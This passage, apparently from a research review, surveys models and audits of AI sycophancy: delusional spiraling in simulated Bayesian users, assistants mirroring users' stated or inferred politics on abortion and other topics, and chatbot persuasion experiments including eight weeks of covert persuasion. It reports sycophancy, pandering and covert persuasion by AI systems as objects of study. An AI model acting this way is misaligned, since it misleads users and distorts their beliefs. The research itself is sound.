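Users might also correct for an assistant's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents a model in which users can do this, to explain why sycophantic advice brought people's choices closer together in the paper's experiment.

Two users lean in opposite directions on a question. The AI has some evidence, which is the same for both, but it shifts its message by an amount b in the direction of each user's leaning. Users don't know b exactly, but they have an idea of how sycophantic such systems tend to be. They subtract the slant they expect, then average the result with their own view, giving it a weight of w. The change in the gap is

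w × [2 × (b − expected b) − old gap]

With an initial gap of 1.2, a slant of 0.3 and a weight of 0.2, users who expect the full slant end up 0.96 apart, just as if the AI had been impartial. Users who expect no slant end up 1.08 apart, so they still converge, but half as much. The gap grows only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the initial gap, or 0.6 here.

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that when everyone expects sycophancy, it does not distort the gap on average. It still does some harm in their model, because users who are less sure how large the slant is give the message less weight. The main question is whether users can know how much slant to subtract. Someone who announces an opinion and gets agreement may suspect flattery, but a user whose politics the assistant inferred from wording has no particular reason to suspect that other people get different answers.

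### When agreement counts as evidence

Chatbots can lead people to extreme views without any averaging of opinions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) seeks to explain reports of people who came out of long chatbot conversations certain of outlandish things. Its simulated user updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability given new evidence.

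The question is a factual one with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts at 50 per cent. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two answers, with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, with whichever claim best supports what the user just said, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random.
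4. The user updates, assuming that the reply was an honest, random piece of evidence.

Honest evidence is right three times for every two times it is wrong, so each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. A user who is 60 per cent confident and hears agreement becomes 69 per cent confident. Twelve more replies on one side than on the other are enough to take confidence past 99 per cent. This user treats agreement as new evidence, whereas an averaging user would simply keep the same opinion. As the user grows more confident, they become more likely to voice the same view again and have it confirmed.

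Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted the users who at any point became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached half at π = 1, where the user's first few remarks alone determined which way they went. At π = 0.8, users split sharply, some quickly becoming sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user, misled fewer people at every level.

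A user who is almost sure of the falsehood will nearly always voice it. Only impartial replies can then support the truth, and 60 per cent of them do, which is 0.6 × (1 − π) of all replies. When π is above one-sixth, that share is less than half, and the conversation tends to strengthen the user's false belief. When π is below one-sixth, the evidence should eventually correct the belief, so some of the users whom Chandra and colleagues counted at low π would probably have recovered.

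Restricting the chatbot to true statements helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one supports the falsehood 64 per cent of the time, and the same reasoning puts the trap's threshold at π of about 0.42. With ten pieces, the chatbot can almost always find one that supports the falsehood, so the restriction achieves very little. A real assistant has far more than two facts to choose from. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π between 0.5 and 0.7.

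Chandra and colleagues also tested users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and who estimate π as they go. Far fewer of these users spiralled. A chatbot that fabricated evidence was less dangerous at high π than at moderate π, because its constant agreement revealed its sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot that selected only true evidence was harder to detect and did more damage to these users than the fabricating one. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's result that informed users are immune, because their model predicts the average gap after one message, while Chandra and colleagues count the people in the tail after a hundred. The tail can grow even when users judge correctly on average.

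### What this does to groups

Individual users can spiral without widening the gap between groups. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a slightly milder chatbot, which generates examples as they would look if the user's view were true, rather than picking the best evidence for that view. They prove that the average belief across a population of such users doesn't change, although each user grows more and more certain.

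Suppose right-wing users start 60 per cent sure that legalising marijuana increases teenage use, and left-wing users start 40 per cent sure. In the long run, 60 per cent of the right-wing users become certain that it does, and the other 40 per cent become certain that it doesn't. For left-wing users the proportions are reversed. The group averages still differ by 20 points, but each group is now split between people who are certain of opposite answers.

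With the same starting beliefs, the fully sycophantic chatbot of Chandra and colleagues (π = 1) widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 48. Under their rule, about 74 per cent of right-wing users and 26 per cent of left-wing users end up certain that use increases. This chatbot's effect on group averages resembles mirroring above 1, whereas the first chatbot's resembles exact mirroring. An impartial chatbot would eventually have brought both groups to the right answer, whatever it is.

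All of this assumes that users count every reply as independent evidence and talk to nobody else. The first assumption suits factual questions better than questions of value. The second leaves out conversations between people, which cause most of the opinion change in averaging models.

### Sycophancy among friends

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, put the friends back. They build on their model of a single user in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, which describes belief by its log-odds, H. At H = 0 the user is undecided, positive values favour a false belief and negative values favour the truth. If the user has no prior leaning, then

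rate of change of H = a·H − r·(e^H − e^(−H))

The first term is feedback from the chatbot. Its strength, a, is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision, at a rate set by r. When a is below 2r, the user stays undecided. Above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and the user settles on one side or the other, but without reaching the certainty of the Bayesian user. With r = 0.5, a = 1.5 leaves users 84 per cent sure of one answer, and a = 2 leaves them 90 per cent sure.

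In the network version, each person is also drawn towards their contacts' beliefs, as in an averaging model, with random noise added. A few well-connected people, the "teachers", ignore everyone else and move steadily towards the truth. The simulated population eventually left the false belief only when it had teachers. Ghosh and colleagues also derive a formula for when this tipping point comes. For a fixed budget, they find that a few teachers who learn fast do better than many who learn slowly, provided the teachers start deep enough in the false belief.

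Users in the main simulation are twice as prone to slide into the false belief as out of it, so the simulation does not show sycophancy creating a false consensus from nothing. Solving the equation with the values given shows that an isolated user settles at 77 per cent sure of the falsehood, and would still settle at 56 per cent without sycophancy. The tipping formula also treats everyone as close to a single average, which suits a population with strong conformity. The formula describes homogenisation around a false belief, with no second camp.

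Suppose the model has two groups with opposite beliefs of equal strength. If each person has k contacts in the other group and each contact has a pull of J, the division can last only if the feedback a is above 2r + 2Jk. With r = 0.5 and J = 0.1, the feedback has to exceed 1 when the groups never meet, 1.2 when everyone has one contact on the other side, and 2 when everyone has five. Conversation across groups therefore raises the sycophancy needed to keep them divided, just as it raises the m needed for the gap to grow in the averaging model. Ghosh and colleagues' formula would be a poor guide to such a society, because it matched their simulations on several kinds of network but failed on the one with tight clusters of mutual friends.

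## Whether assistants answer users differently by group

In the mirroring model, an assistant's effect on the gap between two groups depends largely on m, which is how closely its answers follow each group's views. Researchers can estimate something close to m with an audit, by asking an assistant the same question while posing as users who differ in only one respect, then comparing the replies. Economists test employers for discrimination similarly, by sending them identical CVs under different names.

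Users might reveal their politics to an assistant by stating an opinion on the question itself, such as that marijuana should be illegal, by giving a label, such as "conservative Republican", or by making remarks about other subjects from which the assistant can infer their politics. The distinction matters because an assistant that simply agrees with stated opinions isn't reacting to groups. It will give left-wing and right-wing users different answers on average, because their opinions differ, but it will give the same answer to a left-wing and a right-wing user who both support legalisation.

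An assistant can react to a user's group by moving its position towards the user's, refusing to take a position, or keeping its position but using a warmer tone. In an averaging model, a shift in position changes the opinion the user hears, and a refusal removes it for that round. Tone matters only if it changes how much weight the user gives the answer.

### Stated opinions on abortion

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the most detailed audit of stated opinions. It consists of 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants on five topics. In the abortion conversations, the user says hello, mentions an upcoming election, spends several messages explaining a view, and then asks whether abortion should be legal. Whatever the reply, the user presses twice more for a direct answer. The scripts differ only in the user's views, which vary at random from strongly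 conservative to strongly liberal. Some users reveal no views and go straight to the question.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged each answer. They first decided whether the assistant had taken a position, then scored any position from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. Both judges were also among the assistants tested, but the abortion results held when either judge was used alone.

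| Assistant | Took a position with strongly liberal users | Took a position with strongly conservative users | Average position given to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 8.40 and 4.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | Too few answers to compare |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% | 4.05 and 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | 8.21 and 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% | 8.35 and 6.65 |
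| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, but its position varied with the user's politics. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and typically offered strong conservatives a compromise. Gemma, a Google model, refused all 900 times. Claude mainly varied how often it took a position, which it did in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave strong conservatives favoured legal abortion and others favoured restrictions.

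An assistant's behaviour on abortion does not reliably predict its behaviour on other topics. When Timoneda asked about Catalan independence, Claude refused about 96 per cent of the time whichever side the user was on. Grok took a position in 56 per cent of its answers to strong opponents of independence and 5 per cent of those to strong supporters. DeepSeek had mostly refused to discuss abortion, but on independence it answered most users and agreed with them.

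### A rough value for m

These scores give a rough value of m for GPT-5.5. The strongly liberal user in the script wants abortion to be legal without qualification, and the strongly conservative user wants it banned without exceptions, so suppose that they sit at the two ends of the scale. Their opinions are then 10 points apart and the answers they receive are 3.58 points apart:

m ≈ (8.40 − 4.82) / (10 − 0) = 0.36

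If the users were really at 9 and 1, m would be 0.45. When the cross-group weight is 0.1, mirroring slows agreement only if m is above 0.8, and both values are well below that. GPT-5.5 would therefore bring these users together faster than conversation alone, even though it gives them noticeably different answers.

A single value of m leaves out a difference between the two sides, and which side GPT-5.5 accommodates more depends on the measure. Its first answer averaged 6.79 when it had no information about the user. With strong liberals, the average moved about half of the way to their own position, and with strong conservatives, it moved 29 per cent of the way. But the shift in points was larger for strong conservatives (1.97, compared with 1.61 for strong liberals) because their position was further from the default.

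On Catalan independence, the same calculation gives 0.42 for GPT-5.5 and 0.81 for DeepSeek, whose answers averaged 1.74 for the strongest opponents and 9.81 for the strongest supporters. DeepSeek is therefore right at the threshold. None of these estimates is above 1, so the audit provides little evidence that assistants exaggerate their users' views. But it could hardly have detected exaggeration of the views of users at the ends of the scale, because an answer can't score below 0 or above 10.

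### When most answers are refusals

DeepSeek's abortion answers also give an m of 0.81, but this figure is much less reliable. It is based on the roughly one quarter of answers in which DeepSeek took a position, and those conversations may be unusual. If an assistant took a position with conservative users only when it agreed with them, the measured mirroring would be strong even if most conservative users never received an answer that took a position.

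Timoneda handles the missing answers in several ways. One is to score every refusal at 5, as if the user had received a midpoint answer, which cuts DeepSeek's m from 0.81 to about 0.14. Another is to give the missing answers whatever values would change the result most. For DeepSeek, the effect of moving one step along the five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal could then be anywhere from −2.04 to 2.76 points, so even its direction is uncertain. For GPT-5.5, which seldom refused, the range is 0.32 to 1.08.

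A less severe method assumes that switching users from one identity to another either only adds answers or only removes them. By this method, the difference between DeepSeek's answers to users at the two extremes is at least 7.8 points, which suggests that DeepSeek mirrors users who would get an answer either way. For Claude, the difference could be between −0.4 and 4.6 points. None of these methods quite matches the averaging model, in which users who are refused an answer rely on conversation instead. DeepSeek may mirror some users closely and still have little effect on the average user's opinion.

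The share of refusals also depends on how hard people push. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in 19 per cent of its first answers and at least 95 per cent of its answers when pressed, though many real users probably don't ask three times.

But an assistant can influence a user before it refuses to answer a direct question. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda's judges scored assistants' replies while users were still explaining their views on abortion. By the last of these replies, Mistral averaged 8.26 with strong liberals and 3.65 with strong conservatives, and DeepSeek averaged 6.91 and 2.92. Both assistants then declined most of the direct questions. Even Gemma leaned towards strong liberals in its earlier replies, reaching 7.03, before returning to the midpoint.

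These scores don't always indicate agreement. Claude's last replies to strong conservatives averaged 2.97, which Timoneda describes as accommodation, but every one of those replies argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy to a user who had just rejected all exceptions. Under the scoring rules, an argument for a ban with narrow exceptions scores 2 or 3, even when the assistant is disagreeing with the user.

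Averages that count refusals as neutral can also hide changes between versions. Timoneda's saved Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 used the same abortion script as the July conversations with Grok 4.3. Grok 3's answers averaged 9.24 for strong liberals and 1.90 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3's averaged 4.41 for strong liberals, 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong conservatives. The newer version had stopped accommodating liberals, but with refusals scored at 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. The comparison relies on one judge and few answers, and it can't show whether Grok's developer, xAI, intended the change.

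Refusals can also depend on group differences other than politics, such as language. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 per cent of those asked in English.

### Climate, Nazism and pineapple on pizza

Assistants' answers vary less between users on questions with a settled answer. Timoneda asked whether humans are the main cause of climate change and whether it is a serious threat, using a scale on which 10 stood for the scientific consensus. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged at least 9.8 both with strong sceptics and with people who strongly accepted the evidence. All six assistants condemned Nazism to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly, each averaging 9.6 or higher.

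Grok gave climate sceptics answers further from the scientific consensus, whereas Gemma often refused to answer them. Grok's answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78, compared with 9.64 when it had no information about the user. Most of these answers accepted that humans cause climate change but played down the danger, while between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. Gemma mostly kept to the consensus when it answered, but it refused sceptics nearly half the time. Scoring those refusals at 5 would raise its apparent mirroring from 0.20 to 0.69 points per step. A single average hides the difference between playing down the threat and refusing to answer.

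The last topic was whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which Timoneda included because agreeing with the user about it carries no risk for a developer. Every assistant leaned towards the user's taste. Answers to the first question differed between users who hated pineapple and users who loved it by the equivalent of an m ranging from about 0.34 for Mistral to 0.87 for Grok. Gemma, which refused every question about abortion, was among the most accommodating. Timoneda concludes that assistants hold back on politics because of a policy, not because they are unable to accommodate users. The pizza results do show that they are able to, but are weaker evidence that developers decided topic by topic when to prevent it, since training could produce the same pattern without anyone planning it.

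### Party labels

In Timoneda's abortion conversations, users never name a party or call themselves conservative. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the user gives a label but no opinion. They gave political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. Some questions began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

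Törnberg and Schimmel measured whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents on 500 survey questions where the two groups differ most.

| Who was asking | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No label | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative label moved all six models from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican answers. On a finer measure of distance from each party's answers, it moved them about eight times as far as the progressive label did. Introducing the asker as a university researcher made almost no difference, so the models were reacting to the label's politics and not just to being given an introduction.

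The two labels may have had different effects largely because the models had little room to move left. Going by the published ranges, the progressive label closed roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the remaining distance to fully Democratic answers, and the conservative label closed roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the distance to fully Republican ones. Törnberg and Schimmel prefer this explanation to the idea that models resist conservative users, and note that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right. With only six models, that correlation is suggestive at most. The wording may also have inflated the shift, because a model could take the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican.

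Their other experiment raises a problem for the default position, a0. They asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. Without any label, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for a progressive asker and 19 per cent for a conservative one. When they asked models to describe the person behind an unlabelled question, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Models may therefore already be adapting to an imagined user when they answer an anonymous questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that models' reports of their own reasons are unreliable, but auditors can't assume that leaving out the user's politics reveals an assistant's neutral starting point.

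*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) extended this work to ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part of the study, eight models received short biographies of users, followed by questions from national election surveys. The biographies described 2,700 different users, with political ideology, race, gender, age and education varied independently. Ideology had the largest effect on every model's answers. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6) on a five-point scale, while the other characteristics had small and inconsistent effects. Telling a model only a user's race or age therefore seems to change its political answers little.

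These gaps are harder to convert into m than those for stated opinions, because a biography gives the user's ideology but not their view on each question. If liberals and conservatives were at opposite ends of the scale, m would be between 0.15 and 0.37. If they were only one point apart, the same answers would give values from 0.61 to 1.48, and those above 1 would mean the assistant exaggerates the difference between the groups. People who call themselves liberal or conservative vary widely in their views, so the true figure is probably between these extremes.

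### Politics that the assistant infers

Users may reveal their party without naming it. At the end of each political conversation, Timoneda's users asked the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 to 10, which ran from conservative to liberal in the abortion conversations. Many assistants often declined, but when they answered, their placements rose with the scripted identity's position on the scale. GPT-5.5, for example, placed the strongly conservative user in the abortion conversations at 0.33 on average and the strongly liberal one at 8.44.

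An assistant can infer a user's politics without changing its answers to suit them. After the abortion conversations, users asked whether people should have free access to guns, which had not come up before. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. On a scale where 10 means strict gun control, its answers averaged 3.08 with strong opponents of abortion and 4.46 with strong supporters. It gave a bare "yes" to free access in 35 per cent of its answers to the strongest opponents, but never to a supporter.

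This is the only part of Timoneda's audit that clearly tests group membership, and the evidence is fragile. The two judges disagreed about how to score one-word answers, and with Claude Opus 4.8 as the only judge, the effect on Grok was no longer statistically significant. The test also came right after the assistant was asked to identify the user's politics, which should have made a reaction more likely, yet the other four assistants that answered showed no such carry-over.

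*AI Pandering* found wider effects in ChatGPT-4o and Grok. A DeepSeek model played the users, taking on five political characters from far left to far right without stating their ideology. It argued about immigration, elections and vaccines, and ended each conversation when it judged that it had persuaded the chatbot or never would. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations.

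The chatbots then answered factual questions in the same session. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" in about 60 to 70 per cent of its answers to far-right users, compared with more than 85 per cent for centrists and liberals. Its other answers to far-right users typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT's explanations of global warming and its denials that vaccines do more harm than good did not vary with the user's politics. As in Timoneda's audit, the answers accommodated users least on questions with the strongest scientific consensus.

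Most of these results still mix the effects of stated opinion and inferred identity, because the users had been arguing about elections and vaccines. Restaurant recommendations separate the two better. ChatGPT suggested health-food and vegan restaurants to far-left users much more often than to anyone else, although an opinion on immigration doesn't imply a taste for vegan food. This looks like the stereotyping that kept groups apart in the earlier calculations. But choosing a restaurant isn't a political act, and the gun-control results suggest that assistants don't necessarily stereotype users on policy.

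The DeepSeek characters also expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. *AI Pandering* therefore treats its estimates as an upper limit and adds an analysis of 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. It scores the use of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", from −1 for wholly liberal vocabulary to +1 for wholly conservative. When a user's score was one unit higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 units higher. When comparing conversations by the same user, the difference was 0.42 units.

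These numbers are similar to the m of 0.36 for GPT-5.5, but they measure vocabulary, and an assistant can repeat a user's words while disagreeing with the user. The people in WildChat are also far from typical. A search of several hundred thousand conversations found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues showed experimentally that a question's vocabulary can affect an assistant's position as well as its wording. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms. Changing the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale across ten models. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for models whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed models. Questions built on partisan assumptions, such as that immigrants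 strain public services, moved answers further, by 1.14 points. But those questions differed in more than wording, so part of the shift may reflect agreement with the assumptions rather than a change in policy position.

The average effects were nearly the same in all three countries. All three are English-speaking democracies, though, so assistants might react differently elsewhere.

### Memory, long conversations and flattery

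Most audits consist of a single question or a short script, but regular users may have had months of conversations with an assistant, and many assistants keep a summary of information about each user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 American students a chatbot to use for two weeks. The students sent an average of about 90 messages each. The researchers then used these histories to generate new answers with and without the user's context.

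Researchers measured how readily models approved of a user's conduct when giving personal advice. When the model had a memory profile of the user, approval rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more approving even when the earlier conversation was artificial and unrelated to the user, so a long context can increase flattery without revealing anything about the person.

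For political explanations, by contrast, the students rated how well each one reflected their own views, and context brought explanations closer to those views only if the model could infer them. Forty-five per cent of the students judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had inferred their politics somewhat accurately, and 71 per cent judged the same of GPT-4.1 Mini. When a model had inferred a student's views correctly, its explanations were about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to those views on a four-point scale than when it could not.

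With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the contrast suggests that flattery and political mirroring need separate measures. An assistant that praises left-wing and right-wing users equally, and gives both the same view of marijuana, has an m of 0. If the praise makes users rely on the assistant more, their opinions will converge faster. If the assistant praises only one side, the two groups may rely on it to different degrees, which can keep their opinions apart for a while even though they hear the same answer.

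Assistants may mirror users more in long conversations, even without a stored profile. A study by Nogueira and colleagues, which Timoneda cites, found two to three times as much sycophancy after several turns of sustained argument as in response to a direct question. *AI Pandering* also found that the chatbots' language grew somewhat closer to the user's during a conversation, mostly with far-right users, whose language started furthest from the chatbots'. Estimates from single questions could therefore understate how far an assistant mirrors the people who use it most.

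### Why training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers refine it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. People rank the answers from best to worst.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings.
4. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

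People tend to rank answers higher when they agree with them, so a model trained on those rankings learns to agree with users, even if nobody asks for sycophancy. Raters who prefer answers that match their views on topics as different as abortion and pizza reinforce the same general habit, which the model can then apply to users with quite different opinions.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* derives a similar result from economic theory. It shows that an AI whose objective rewards both accuracy and how well off its user feels has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe. As in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who expect the tilt can subtract the predictable part. But they still learn less, because the AI's messages respond less to the facts.

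Preference training may not explain every reaction. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that political terms could shift a model's answers simply because they appear alongside particular opinions in the text it first learned from. Someone who asks about "illegal aliens" may get an answer more supportive of restricting immigration because texts that use the phrase tend to support it, whether or not the model has inferred anything about the user. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model before and after each training stage, which this study did not do.

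After training, developers can also add hidden instructions on how to handle politics, block some questions from reaching the model, or alter its answers before users see them. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these steps produced a refusal.

### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their assistants to be politically neutral. According to Timoneda, the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, covers political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". OpenAI tests for bias with about 500 prompts, each written in five versions with different political slants. Anthropic says it aims for even-handedness, meaning equal treatment of the two sides. It tests models with paired prompts that request arguments for opposing positions, and publishes the scores and refusal rates of its own and competitors' models.

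Both tests use single prompts and vary the slant of the request, not who makes it. Neither company's statement covers how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. An assistant could do well on paired prompts by writing equally good essays for and against legal abortion, and still give liberal and conservative users different answers when they ask what it thinks.

Timoneda interprets the abortion results as showing that neither company's assistant treated the two sides equally. xAI had different aims, and its leaders promoted Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke". Grok 4.3's answers on abortion leaned in that anti-"woke" direction.

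An assistant can be even-handed by giving both sides the same answer or by moving equally far towards each. A test that checks only whether an assistant favours one side would pass the second kind, even though its m is above 0. An audit of political neutrality therefore needs to report how far an assistant moves towards users on each side, as well as whether it treats the two sides equally.

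## How far users' opinions move, and in which direction

The audits suggest that assistants usually shift their answers part of the way towards a user's view. Whether this changes public opinion depends on users' reliance, β, which is the change in a user's opinion divided by its original distance from the assistant's answer. Experiments measure the change but seldom the position of the answer, so most estimates of β require guessing the distance.

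The chatbot's instructions matter too. Many researchers tell a chatbot to change people's minds, and their experiments show how much influence a conversation can have. But an assistant that reacts to a user's group is usually answering a question or agreeing with the user, so experiments on those situations are more relevant to the two users.

### Chatbots told to persuade

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* summarises two of the largest experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues conducted more than 77,000 surveys in Britain, using 19 language models and about 700 political issues. Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about election candidates on more than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland, and about a local ballot measure on another 500 Americans. Both teams asked for ratings from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and found that it moved opinions on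 an issue by roughly 10 points.

Effects on attitudes to candidates were less consistent. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters shifted by 10 percentage points or more in many cases.

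The argument for homogenisation requires people on both sides to move towards the same answer. In a University of Washington experiment described in GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, politically biased chatbots nudged both Democrats and Republicans towards views they had opposed, which supports the argument. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, participants had only a few exchanges with the chatbot, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

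Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people react against a chatbot that contradicts them. In two experiments with 1,035 American adults, a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini argued against each person's most polarised view, on a topic such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, while a control group chatted about something non-political. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than the control group. When the chatbot also acknowledged their position and asked questions, they felt warmer towards other people who disagreed with them.

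In the mirroring model, a chatbot that argues the opposite of what each user thinks has a negative m and draws both camps towards the middle. Hruschka and Appel's participants knew they were talking to an AI, though, and it did not claim to belong to either side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, a chatbot presented itself to 1,983 Americans as a Democrat or a Republican, and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Participants' own positions did not clearly differ between the four conditions. This gives no sign that people move away from an out-group chatbot, but it suggests that a party label may weaken a chatbot's influence.

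### A debate in which the model moved further

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how far the positions of both the user and the chatbot moved during a conversation. They gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue the opposite view. In one of these groups, the model also received personal details about the user. The control group read a fixed statement opposing their view.

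| Group | Average change in people's opinions (five-point scale) | Average change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

After adjusting for topic, Jiang and colleagues estimate that the standard chatbot moved people 0.12 points more than the statement did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model itself moved 1.20 points. With personalisation, the chatbot moved people an estimated 0.18 points more than the statement did, and the model moved 1.46 points.

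The control group also read an opposing argument, so the 0.12 measures what debating adds to reading and does not show that people ignored the chatbot. The figures also count movement in either direction, so the distance between person and model is more informative. With the standard chatbot, this distance shrank by 1.75 points, from 3.46 to 1.71. The model's own movement can explain at most 1.19 points of this, so people must have moved towards the model by at least 0.56 points on average, or 16 per cent of the original distance.

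The model moved about 34 per cent of the way towards the user, and the personalised version moved about 42 per cent. These figures are close to the m of 0.36 that Timoneda's abortion scores imply for GPT-5.5, even though this model had instructions to disagree.

Participants noticed that the model had moved closer to them but greatly underestimated how far. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users can subtract the slant they expect, but people who underestimate how far an assistant has adapted to them will subtract too little.

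### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

A short debate in a paid study may be a poor guide to everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built their own general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, participants were in one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

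- For the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view on basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
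|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could be zero.

Part of the explanation is that the covert arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But the arguments also had little effect on users who did encounter them. Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

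The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert argument in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. With a seven-day window, it was 0.059. Fading influence would produce this pattern, but Velez and colleagues warn against a causal reading because the groups depend on what users chose to talk about. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

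Users also rated the chatbot that covertly argued with them as somewhat more biased, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Because the chatbot always argued against the user, it narrowed the gap between supporters and opponents of basic income. The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, bringing the two sides 0.64 closer. The study had no group in which the chatbot argued for what users already believed, which is the case that matters most for polarisation.

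### Conversations without instructions to persuade

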